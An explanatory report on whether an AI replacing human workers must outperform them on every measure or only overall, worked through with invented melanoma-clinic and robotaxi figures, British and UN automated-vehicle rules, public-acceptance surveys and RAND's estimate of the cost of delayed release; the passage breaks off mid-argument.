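# Must an AI That Replaces Human Workers Beat Them on Every Measure, or Only Overall?

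## What the two standards require

Hospitals, transport regulators and employers increasingly have to decide whether an AI system may take over work that people do now. They usually start by comparing the system with the people, such as driverless cars with human drivers, or dermatologists with a program that examines photographs of skin. If the AI does better at everything, or worse at everything, the comparison settles the matter. The decision is harder when the AI does better on some measures and worse on others.

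A hypothetical clinic checks moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and its managers are thinking of giving the work to an AI. The figures below are invented and represent true long-run rates, so differences between them are not due to chance.

| Per 10,000 people checked | Dermatologists | AI | AI at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 11 | No |
| False alarms (harmless moles cut out) | 1,500 | 600 | Yes |
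| People waiting over a month for a result | 4,000 | 200 | Yes |
| Cost | €900,000 | €150,000 | Yes |

A manager who holds the AI to an *every-measure standard* will refuse the change because the AI misses one more melanoma, and under this standard no saving of time or money makes up for that. A manager who applies an *overall standard* to the same figures in the table will probably accept the change, because this manager considers one extra miss less important than 900 fewer needless operations, 3,800 fewer long waits and €750,000 in savings.

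### The definitions

The relevant measures are numbered 1 to n, and each is stated as a harm, so a lower figure is better. The human workers' figure on measure i is hᵢ, and the AI's is aᵢ.

Under the every-measure standard, the AI may replace the people only if it is no worse than they are on each measure and better on at least one:

aᵢ ≤ hᵢ for every i, and aᵢ < hᵢ for at least one i.

Under the overall standard, the AI may replace them if its total expected results are better, even if it is worse on some measures. The simplest version gives each measure a weight wᵢ, a positive number for how bad one unit of that harm is, and compares the sums:

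w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ < w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ.

Economists call the every-measure condition Pareto dominance, after Vilfredo Pareto. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Welfare economics usually applies this to people, so a Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Comparing workers applies it to measures instead, so an AI can dominate human workers and still leave some individuals worse off. If the AI missed nine melanomas rather than eleven, it would dominate the dermatologists in the table, but some of those nine patients might be people whose cancer a dermatologist would have caught.

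Dominance also leaves many pairs of options unranked. In the table, neither the AI nor the dermatologists dominate the other, so the AI's failure to meet the every-measure standard does not show that the dermatologists are better. The standard favours whoever does the work now. If the AI already held the job, the dermatologists would fail the same test on three of the four measures.

The overall standard always ranks the two, but only after someone has set *exchange rates* between different harms, such as missed cancers and euros spent. An exchange rate is how much of one harm counts as equal to one unit of another. Suppose the clinic converts everything into false alarms, counting a missed melanoma as 200 false alarms, and ten long waits or €1,000 of spending as one false alarm. The dermatologists' total is then 2,000 + 1,500 + 400 + 900 = 4,800. The AI's is 2,200 + 600 + 20 + 150 = 2,970,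 so the clinic chooses the AI. It would make the same choice at any rate below 2,030 false alarms per missed melanoma. Above that rate the dermatologists win, and a clinic might well set it that high, since a missed melanoma can kill.

Risk analysts have long used one such rate, the value of a statistical life, which is what a company or the public would pay to reduce risk by the equivalent of one death. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of university lecture slides, give about 25 million kroner per prevented death for Norwegian transport. For the offshore industry they give 20 to 100 million, and as much as 500 million in extreme cases. The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, for the same harm in the same country. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem, using the example of melanoma detection.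 A developer can multiply the penalty for one type of error by a factor that reflects its importance. But a valid factor exists only if a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, and some ethicists deny that it can be.

If the AI is no worse than human workers on any measure and better on at least one, its weighted sum is lower whatever the weights, so it also passes the overall standard. If it is worse on even one measure, a large enough weight on that measure will make it fail the overall standard. The every-measure standard therefore requires the AI to win at every possible exchange rate between the measures. This suits people who cannot agree on a rate or refuse to set one, but it means that an absurd rate, say a million false alarms per missed melanoma, can block the AI just as a sensible one can.

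### What the overall standard looks like as a rule

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the overall standard in its simplest form, as a theorem about organisations. A whole task goes to the AI if the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the human worker's, and none of it does if the AI's cost is higher. The rule is all-or-nothing because the model is linear, so each additional unit of work given to the AI saves as much as the one before. If costs interact or are nonlinear, a mix of people and AI can be cheapest.

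Drug assessors use straight sums to combine a medicine's benefits and risks into one score, but Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2018) warn in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score* that this method can recommend a drug with no benefit, or one with extreme risk. It also keeps the relative importance of benefit and risk fixed, however large or small either is. In the clinic, a straight sum would count the hundredth missed melanoma exactly as much as the first. An overall standard must therefore combine the measures in some way, but it need not use a straight sum.

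Vehicle safety has official versions of both standards. A German government ethics commission adopted the overall standard in 2017. Its rule 2, quoted by Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, allows the licensing of automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. To estimate total risk, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each traffic scenario by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds the results.

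Three years later, an expert group for the European Commission took the opposite position in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). According to Koopman and Widen, its first recommendation is that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm to road users falls. This is an every-measure standard, with each category of road user as a measure. Koopman and Widen cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It has a positive risk balance because it saves 900 lives overall, but it fails the European recommendation because more pedestrians die.

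French law sits somewhere between the two standards. It requires automated road transport systems to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to existing or comparable ones. Haugen and Rausand explain that under an older French rule of this type, for guided transport such as railways, only the overall level of safety counts, and particular risks may shift. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), the state transport safety service's guide to the road rule, also allows a gain in one part of a system to compensate for a shortfall in another, if the applicant can justify it. But in practice there is much less room for such trade-offs than the word "globally" suggests, because applicants may not count the lives they would save by drawing travellers out of ordinary cars, and they have to make their safety case hazard by hazard.

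### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about whether an AI is "better than humans" often involve three questions, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise about the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify the level. Should the AI be compared with the average person or the best one? Is it enough for the AI to be almost as good, or must it be far better? Must it do better on one metric or on all, and can gains on some metrics offset losses on others?

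Only the offsetting question separates the every-measure standard from the overall standard. The other two can still flip the verdict, as the clinic shows.

The *human baseline* is the group of people the AI is compared with, together with their recorded performance. If the clinic's general practitioners do the checks now and miss 14 melanomas per 10,000 people, the AI's 11 is an improvement. If the general practitioners are also no better than the dermatologists on the other measures, the AI passes both standards. Vehicle regulators must also choose a baseline. British law compares automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a comparison with only unimpaired drivers, which leaves drunk driving out of the human record.

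How much better the AI must be matters as much. If the clinic counts up to one extra miss per 10,000 people as "no worse", it has set a *margin*, the largest shortfall it will ignore, and the AI passes the every-measure standard even though it has not improved. With margins, an AI could also pass on every measure and still lose on the total, if it is slightly worse on three measures, within the margin each time, and barely better on the fourth.

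Other people want a large overall improvement. Koopman and Widen report survey research by Liu and colleagues in which people might tolerate a self-driving car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. They contrast this with a well-known report by Kalra and Groves, which argued for deployment at a 10% improvement. These figures are for total safety. Someone who demands a hundredfold improvement may be content if all of it goes to car occupants, with cyclists no safer or even slightly worse off.

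A middle position allows offsetting but sets a *floor*, a minimum on one measure that no gain elsewhere can offset. The clinic could apply the overall standard and add that it will never accept more than 12 missed melanomas per 10,000 people. The AI would still get the job. Among approaches to reducing risk, Haugen and Rausand distinguish "utility", which puts resources where they do society the most good, from "equality", under which no member of society should bear a risk above a given level. A floor adds part of the equality approach to an overall standard. Whether it is fair to let one group's gains make up for another's losses is an ethical question that arithmetic cannot settle.

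### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever sets the threshold can make two mistakes. A *harmful release* occurs when the AI takes over and does more harm than the people would have done. A *harmful delay* occurs when the people keep the work and harm that the AI would have prevented continues.

The every-measure standard protects better against the release of a harmful AI, but it also delays the release of useful ones. The clinic treats one missed melanoma as being as bad as 200 false alarms. By that weighting, refusing the AI is a mistake, because for every 10,000 people checked, refusal leads to 900 more needless operations and 3,800 more long waits, while catching only one more melanoma. If a missed melanoma were instead as bad as 3,000 false alarms, releasing the AI would be the mistake. Harm from delay is much harder to see than harm from release. A patient with a scar from the removal of a harmless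 mole can't know that the AI would have left it alone, whereas the family of a patient whose melanoma the AI missed knows what to blame.

The German commission tried to guard against both. It ruled out licensing without a positive risk balance. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, it also called automated driving an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. Koopman and Widen distrust such an imperative when the benefit is still a forecast, because a company can use the promise of fewer deaths later to excuse more danger now. They point to a death during testing in 2018, which came well before one would be expected at the human fatality rate. The objection is fair, but it concerns evidence more than offsetting, because a company that overrates its system can release a harmful one under either standard.

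### Replacing a worker and assisting one

Both standards apply to an AI that takes over the work. An AI that helps a person do the work faces a different test, because the person can catch some of its errors. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, an AI that works perfectly every time can replace the human, while an unreliable one needs people to correct it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues apply this distinction to a hospital. An AI that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients has to outperform dermatologists, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to general practitioners.

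Assistance can also make replacement harder to justify, because the clinic's alternative to the AI alone may be a dermatologist who uses the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who make a common error, treating the AI's advice as new evidence even where it repeats what they already know. When the person's information overlaps moderately with the AI's, the two together still beat the person alone, so the AI must beat the pair before it should work unaided. When the overlap is large, double counting removes the benefit of working together, and the AI need only beat the unaided person. In both cases, the AI alone does best in the model once its ability passes a certain level.

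Kulveit (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argues that AI researchers test for the wrong thing, because their benchmarks mostly reward systems for beating people on separate tasks. That is a good reason to also test how well people and AI work together. But a replacement standard is still needed, because when an employer proposes to remove the person, someone has to decide whether the AI is good enough alone.

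For driverless cars, medical AI, aircraft automation and general-purpose AI alike, that decision involves the same choices, roughly in this order:

1. which people to compare the AI with, and on which measures;
2. whether gains on some measures may pay for losses on others;
3. how much evidence it takes to show that the AI is no worse, and within what margin;
4. if gains may pay for losses, which exchange rates and floors to use;
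5. which standard suits the job in hand.

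## Choosing the humans and the measures

Suppose a taxi firm wants to replace its drivers with automated cars, and the city will agree only if the cars are as safe as human drivers. Over 10 million miles, the cars have 14 injury crashes, ten that injure people in cars and four that injure pedestrians or cyclists. Whether the cars meet the city's condition depends on which human drivers it compares them with. The figures below are invented, apply to the same streets and hours, and again represent true long-run rates. For the overall standard, the city counts all injury crashes equally.

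| Injury crashes per 10 million miles | People in cars | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total | Automated taxi (10 + 4 = 14) on the every-measure standard | Automated taxi on the overall standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the city | 20 | 6 | 26 | Passes | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | 12 | 4 | 16 | Passes | Passes |
| The firm's own drivers | 15 | 3 | 18 | Fails | Passes |
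| The firm's drivers, assisted by AI | 9 | 3 | 12 | Fails | Fails |
| The best drivers in the city | 6 | 2 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

### Five possible baselines

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure, because it only requires dividing total crashes by total miles, though that average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A self-driving car that beats it will reduce crashes if it replaces a random sample of driving, but a taxi firm replaces sober professionals. If the firm's drivers had 12 crashes, replacing them with a car that had 14 would make the streets more dangerous, even though the car comfortably beat the city's average.

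The careful and competent driver is a legal standard that British courts use to judge careless and dangerous driving, as *Automated vehicles* (2025), by the British charity the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), explains. Police forces do not keep a separate crash record for such drivers, so someone has to construct the baseline, for example by removing drunk and distracted drivers from the data. It is hard to decide how much to remove because, as RoSPA points out, even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses. An analyst who removes every crash that followed a lapse ends up with a baseline that includes hardly any crashes and that no real driver could match.

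Comparing an AI with the best expert makes sense if that expert would otherwise do the work, but there are usually too few such experts. The best dermatologist in a country cannot examine everyone's moles, so an AI that does worse than her may still improve on the care most patients get. Requiring an AI to beat the best human on every measure is also a problem because different people may be best on different measures. The driver who is safest around cyclists may not be the safest on fast roads. If a city takes the lowest crash rate in each situation from a different driver, it sets a standard that no single driver meets.

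The people the AI would displace are the right baseline for predicting what will change. In the table, the firm's drivers have more crashes than a careful and competent driver, perhaps because they work long shifts, but they hurt fewer pedestrians, perhaps because they know where people step into the road. Replacing them with the automated taxi would lose that advantage. Used alone, though, this baseline favors bad employers, because a firm with dangerous drivers could replace them with a dangerous machine and still report an improvement. Sometimes the AI displaces nobody. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that when an AI makes an entirely new procedure possible, there is no existing performance to compare it with, so someone must decide directly which harms are acceptable.

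The last baseline is a person who works with AI, and it changes as technology improves. When the British government consulted on driverless cars in 2022, some respondents wanted the comparison to be with an average driver in a modern car with driver assistance. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), its reply to that consultation, cites an assessment by two car-testing programmes in which cars with low-speed automatic emergency braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than equivalent cars without it. An automated taxi that crashes less often than drivers of ten-year-old cars may therefore crash more often than the same drivers in new ones.

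A person with AI does not always outperform a person without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. The paper models the effect of assistance as the gain from what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from the person's mistakes in using it. Someone who used the advice perfectly could never do worse than the AI alone, since they could follow it whenever their own knowledge added nothing. So the AI alone makes better decisions than the pair only if the pair loses more from the person's mistakes in using the advice than it gains from the person's own knowledge. An employer who tests the AI against badly trained pairs therefore makes it easier for the AI to win, and better training might remove the case for replacement.

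Comparing the AI with the workers it would displace shows whether the change will help. A second comparison, with a careful and competent worker, is also needed to guard against replacing bad work with slightly less bad work. British law on automated vehicles uses something close to both comparisons.

### How Britain chose

In 2018 the British government asked two public bodies that advise on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law on automated vehicles. They consulted on three possible safety standards. An automated vehicle could be:

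- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- overall, safer than the average human driver.

Only the last of these explicitly uses an overall standard. The other two specify which human to compare the AI with, but not whether fewer crashes of one kind can make up for more of another.

The middle option is a modest standard for one driver but an extremely strict one for a fleet. RoSPA estimates that a typical British driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, and that a serious or fatal collision happens roughly once every one to two million miles. Most drivers will therefore never have such a collision, let alone cause one. At the human rate, a fleet that covers 100 million miles a year would have 50 to 100 of these collisions annually, and the rule would require it to cause none.

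*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's latest consultation document, reports that respondents agreed on little except that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission also includes the views that all three standards were too low and that risk should be fairly distributed. The commissions concluded that acceptable safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, and left the decision to ministers.

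Ministers preferred the careful and competent driver as the standard. They argued that this driver is safer than the average one, who may be tired, distracted or drunk, and that a higher bar might keep useful vehicles off the road. The Department for Transport consulted on the idea and classed 56% of 66 usable responses as favourable, 39% as unfavourable and 5% as neutral. People who answer government consultations are not a representative sample of the public, so the percentages show little about what most people want, but it is informative that none of the opponents thought the standard too strict.

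Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* turned the preference into law and added a second requirement. The government must write a statement of safety principles, and must frame it with a view to securing two things:

1. authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers;
2. road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles on the roads than it would otherwise be.

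Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before ministers can authorise any vehicle.

The two requirements use different baselines. The first compares a vehicle with a model driver, while the second compares two futures for the country's roads and so also depends on whose journeys the vehicles replace. The automated taxi in the table meets the first requirement, with 14 crashes against 16. But if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, it adds traffic and crashes to the roads and fails the second. A worse car, with 20 crashes, would fail the first requirement but could still meet the second if it mainly drove drunk people home.

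### Why not a higher bar?

The Act allows ministers to demand more than careful and competent driving, but in the draft statement of June 2026 they propose not to. *Automated vehicles* gives several reasons. Nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent, and respondents who described one mostly listed the behaviour that others had listed for careful and competent driving. Extra British requirements would also go beyond the international rules, which would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits the department expects.

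The first reason is weak, because the department also admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The argument from delay is better, but it depends on how long a stricter rule would hold vehicles back and how many crashes those vehicles would have prevented in that time, and the department gives neither number. The harm from delay, discussed in the previous section, also has to be weighed against the harm from release, whose size is unknown.

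RoSPA wants automated vehicles to be safer than a careful driver, a standard it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". It reasons that machines with better sensors and constant attention should do better than people who tire. That is a sensible aim for a company, but it is harder to defend as a condition of entry, because a car that only equals a careful driver is already safer than much of the traffic around it. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supports the draft principles as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

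### Testing behaviour instead of counting crashes

Some respondents suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as the safest drivers'. The department rejected setting one for now. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates, human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures would also come too late, because ministers must decide before the vehicles have driven many miles in Britain.

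Under the draft, ministers would assess how the vehicle drives. The department described a careful and competent driver under five headings: controlling the vehicle, handling hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that British driving examiners use, initially to judge commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

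The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. The weakest step in this argument is the inference from behaviour to safety. A driving test can be short because people who have some driving abilities usually have the others, so an examiner who sees a learner handle a busy junction can assume that the learner also recognises a child in a Halloween costume. That assumption may fail for a machine, and the department itself expects automated vehicles to differ from people in ways that may create new risks. The behavioural test can therefore keep bad automated drivers off the road, but it doesn't prove that the Act's two aims have been met. For that, ministers will have to rely on the yearly monitoring of real crashes that the Act also requires.

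A company may still offer crash statistics as evidence, but the draft limits which human drivers it can use for comparison. The data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This would rule out, for example, simply comparing a robotaxi in a sunny American suburb with all British drivers. The department cites the American crash record of Waymo, the robotaxi company, only as a sign that current systems can beat an average driver, and it notes that other companies' vehicles may do less well.

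The draft is less clear about groups of road users. The department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which is an every-measure standard. But the proposed principle only requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If the taxi firm's cars injure four pedestrians and cyclists where its drivers injured three, they break the rule in the department's explanation but may satisfy the principle. The principle's wording matters more because it is what ministers would apply.

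### The United Nations regulation

The department relies heavily on international rules, but as of early December 2026 the binding part of them, Regulation 185, is not yet law. A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the rules, the first global ones for fully autonomous vehicles, on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 has to go through a longer treaty procedure. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Without enough objections, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

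The regulation requires, as a "general concept", that automated vehicles be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. This is nearly the British wording, but manufacturers have wide freedom in applying it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance, under which each manufacturer explains how it has determined and applied the concept. The manufacturer may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour, or do both, and no approach counts as better than another. The forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, describe rules that rely more on a company's safety management, its written safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

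Two manufacturers could thus meet the same requirement by comparing their systems with quite different human drivers. One might use a simulated driver who never looks away from the road, and another a set of crash records that excludes drunk drivers. National authorities can question these choices, but the shared wording does not guarantee the same level of safety. This weakens the British argument for matching the international standard, at least on safety levels. The argument that common procedures save companies time and money still holds.

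### How much safer people want machines to be

If acceptable risk is a political question, surveys are relevant to it. The figures of four to five times as safe and a hundred times as safe come from a study by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) describes their method. They surveyed a convenience sample of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half, chosen at random, judged risks from human-driven cars, and the other half judged risks from self-driving cars. Each person rated death rates, such as one death per so many kilometres, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

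Respondents accepted four to five times as much risk from human drivers as from self-driving cars. A self-driving fleet would have to prevent 75–80% of road deaths to meet that standard. The hundredfold figure comes from comparing the worldwide road death rate, 17.4 per 100,000 people, with the rate that half of the respondents would accept from self-driving cars. The worldwide rate was about 350 times as high.

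The two results are odd together, because if people accept four to five times more risk from human drivers, the human risk they accept is still only about a seventieth to a ninetieth of today's risk. By that standard they would reject ordinary driving, yet people get into cars every day. The hundredfold demand probably reflects how people react to death rates on paper more than any special distrust of machines. The four-to-fivefold ratio is better evidence of a double standard, because both groups judged risks in the same way. But it comes from one city, at a time when few people had ridden in a driverless car.

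People also compare the machine with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed American drivers online. Most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. If a driver believes she has half the average number of crashes, she would expect a car that is 10% safer than average to make her trips 80% more dangerous.

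A driver who thinks she is safer than average may be right. A few very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average, though most cannot be safer than the median driver. But she cannot easily check, because serious crashes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of skill. Her own driving is the right comparison when she is choosing whether to ride in a self-driving car, but it is the wrong one for a regulator, who must also protect people from drivers who overrate themselves.

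British evidence points in the same direction but doesn't give a multiple. The department commissioned six workshops in three places and found moderate support for the careful and competent standard, with stronger support once people understood that the standard was higher than average driving. In a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, many respondents did not treat safety as a priority, but a standard above careful and competent could raise support significantly. These results show what might make driverless cars popular, but a regulator who wants to prevent the most injuries also needs the crash figures, because a vehicle can save lives before the public is ready to trust it.

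### When accuracy hides the errors that matter

After choosing which humans to compare the AI with, evaluators have to choose what to measure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could reach a similar figure by calling every mole harmless.

Accuracy can be badly misleading. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 patients at the clinic from the previous section have melanoma. A program that always answers "harmless" would be right for 99.5% of the patients but would miss all 50 melanoma cases.

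| | Dermatologists | AI | Program that always answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 11 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,500 | 600 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 80% | 78% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are melanoma) | 2.6% | 6.1% | No alarms |
| F1 score (recall and precision combined) | 5.0% | 11.3% | 0% |

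The useless program ranks first on accuracy and the dermatologists rank last, because accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, and false alarms are far more common.

The F1 score, a standard way to combine recall and precision, exposes the useless program. But it also gives the AI 11.3% and the dermatologists 5.0%, which makes the AI look more than twice as good even though it misses more cancers. A developer can give recall more weight by raising a parameter, β, which F1 sets at 1. In the clinic, β would have to exceed 26 before the dermatologists scored higher. Few hospital managers could say what a β of 26 means for a patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues criticize such scores because they contain a judgement about how bad each error is, which outsiders struggle to work out.

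Another common score, the AUROC, is the chance that the system rates a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless mole. It summarises performance over all possible alarm settings, but the clinic will use only one. Reporting recall and precision separately avoids these problems, but the clinic must then set a minimum for each. If it sets one more strictly than the other, it makes the same judgement explicitly.

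A tool that only sorts patients for a dermatologist to examine can be held to a lower standard than one that replaces the dermatologist, because a false alarm leads to an appointment rather than an operation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that such a tool could even be allowed to perform worse than the existing procedure. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the patients it does not flag. If they wait a little longer for the same dermatologist, a miss only delays their examination. If nobody examines them, the AI has in effect replaced the dermatologist for those patients, and it should meet the standard for replacement on missed cancers.

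The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves most of these choices to the developer. In the Act, accuracy means how well a system does its intended job, so a high percentage of right answers is not enough by itself. The developer must list and justify its metrics and report expected accuracy both overall and for the specific people or groups concerned. If a melanoma detector works well on average but badly on dark skin, its developer would have to disclose the gap. But the Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, names no metric or pass mark, and does not explicitly require developers to report different kinds of error separately. European standards bodies are working on more detailed rules, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect to cover procedure but avoid the hard questions of value.

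### How finely to divide the measures

Suppose the clinic's AI improves and now misses nine melanomas, while the dermatologists miss ten. It beats them on all four of the clinic's measures, so it passes the every-measure standard. The managers then divide the misses by skin tone. Among patients with lighter skin, the AI misses six and the dermatologists miss eight. Among patients with darker skin, the AI misses three and the dermatologists miss two, so the same AI now fails the standard.

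Splitting a measure by patient group can only make the every-measure standard harder to meet. If the AI and the dermatologists see the same mix of patients, each one's overall error rate is the average of its rates in the groups, weighted by group size. So an AI that is no worse in any group cannot be worse overall, but it can easily be worse in some group even when its overall rate is better.

The number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, three skin tones and two types of camera make 48 groups, and with two kinds of error the AI must pass 96 comparisons. Even if it had a 95% chance of truly being at least as good on each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 96 would be below 1%, before allowing for statistical noise in small groups. If every patient were a separate group, the standard would require the AI to catch every melanoma that the dermatologists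 would have caught, which no useful system is likely to do.

Dividing the test data into too few groups can also hide failures. Developers often build test sets with the right proportions of each sex and each ethnic group, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that such a set can still misrepresent combinations of the two, such as Black women, and so miss failures in those groups. Pooling photographs from different devices can likewise hide a failure on one device.

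A clinic therefore needs a reason for each division, and there are two good ones. A group may have its own claim to protection, as pedestrians do because they bear the risk of cars they never chose to ride in. Or there may be a known way for the AI to fail in that group, for example because its training data contained few pictures of dark skin. Neither reason applies to patients born on a Tuesday. Some divisions will remain disputed because groups can overlap. A child on a bicycle, for example, belongs to two of the groups mentioned in the draft British principles, which are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

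Splitting a measure into several has less effect on the overall standard. If the clinic splits missed melanomas by skin tone and gives every miss the same weight as before, the total does not change. But the result still depends on which harms the clinic counts. For automated vehicles, RoSPA wants regulators to look beyond collisions to near misses, harassment, passengers who feel trapped, and people who stop walking or cycling because they fear the vehicles. In crash statistics, that last harm would look like an improvement, because cars hit fewer people when fewer people walk or cycle.

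### Choosing the measures after seeing the results

A developer who already knows the results can often pass either standard without improving the AI. The clinic's original AI fails the every-measure standard only because it missed 11 melanomas and the dermatologists missed 10. If the developer merges missed melanomas and false alarms into a single measure called "diagnostic errors", the AI has 611 and the dermatologists have 1,510, so the AI now beats them on every measure in the table.

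A developer can use a similar trick with the overall standard. If the clinic counts a missed melanoma as 3,000 false alarms and keeps its other exchange rates, the AI loses by 33,770 to 32,800. The developer then points out that patients could photograph their moles at home and save 10,000 journeys, and proposes to count ten journeys as one false alarm. This adds 1,000 to the dermatologists' total, and the AI wins by 30. Journeys are a real burden, and a clinic might reasonably have included them from the start, but the result is suspect because the developer went looking for one more benefit after the AI had lost.

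Someone who wants to keep the dermatologists can do the same in reverse. With 96 comparisons to search, they will almost certainly find a group in which the AI looks worse, whether or not the difference is real.

The defence is to have someone who does not profit from the answer write down the baseline, the measures, the groups and any exclusions before anyone sees the results. The AI Act gives this job to the developer, who must justify the choice of metrics but may know the results by then. A list written in advance will sometimes miss a harm that only shows up in use. The clinic should then add it to the list, disclose that it was added late, and check it on new patients before basing the decision on it.

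## Whether gains may pay for losses

Even after a city has chosen its baseline and measures, it may have to decide whether to allow a driverless car that is safer for most road users but more dangerous for some. Suppose the car would cut yearly road deaths from 100 to 65, but five more pedestrians would die each year. The simplest argument for the overall standard is that 35 more people would die each year if the city refused the car. The argument for the every-measure standard is that pedestrians would face more danger and get nothing in return.

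### What waiting costs

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by refusal comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. In 2017 they compared three policies for releasing automated cars to consumers. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. All three concern total safety, so the model does not show whether car users' gains may offset pedestrians' losses. But it does estimate the harm from delay, which is also the main drawback of requiring an AI to beat humans on every measure.

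Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that estimates each year's deaths with and without automated cars. The user must supply the inputs: how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, when and how widely automated cars spread, how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of these inputs, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

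| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. Releasing them early saves 520,000 more lives, even though drivers take longer to adopt them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, as finding that the permissive policy saved more lives in the short term under "nearly all conditions" and in the long term under all of them. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only where cars improved fast without wide release, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

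They thought so because the software gets safer as the cars drive more miles on more kinds of road, and small test fleets cover few miles. A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on this. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars improve at the same speed whether or not anyone can buy them, from 10% safer than human drivers today to 90% safer in 20 years. If they go on sale today, their share of all miles grows by two percentage points a year until it reaches 80%. If they go on sale in year 20, they reach 80% within 30 years.

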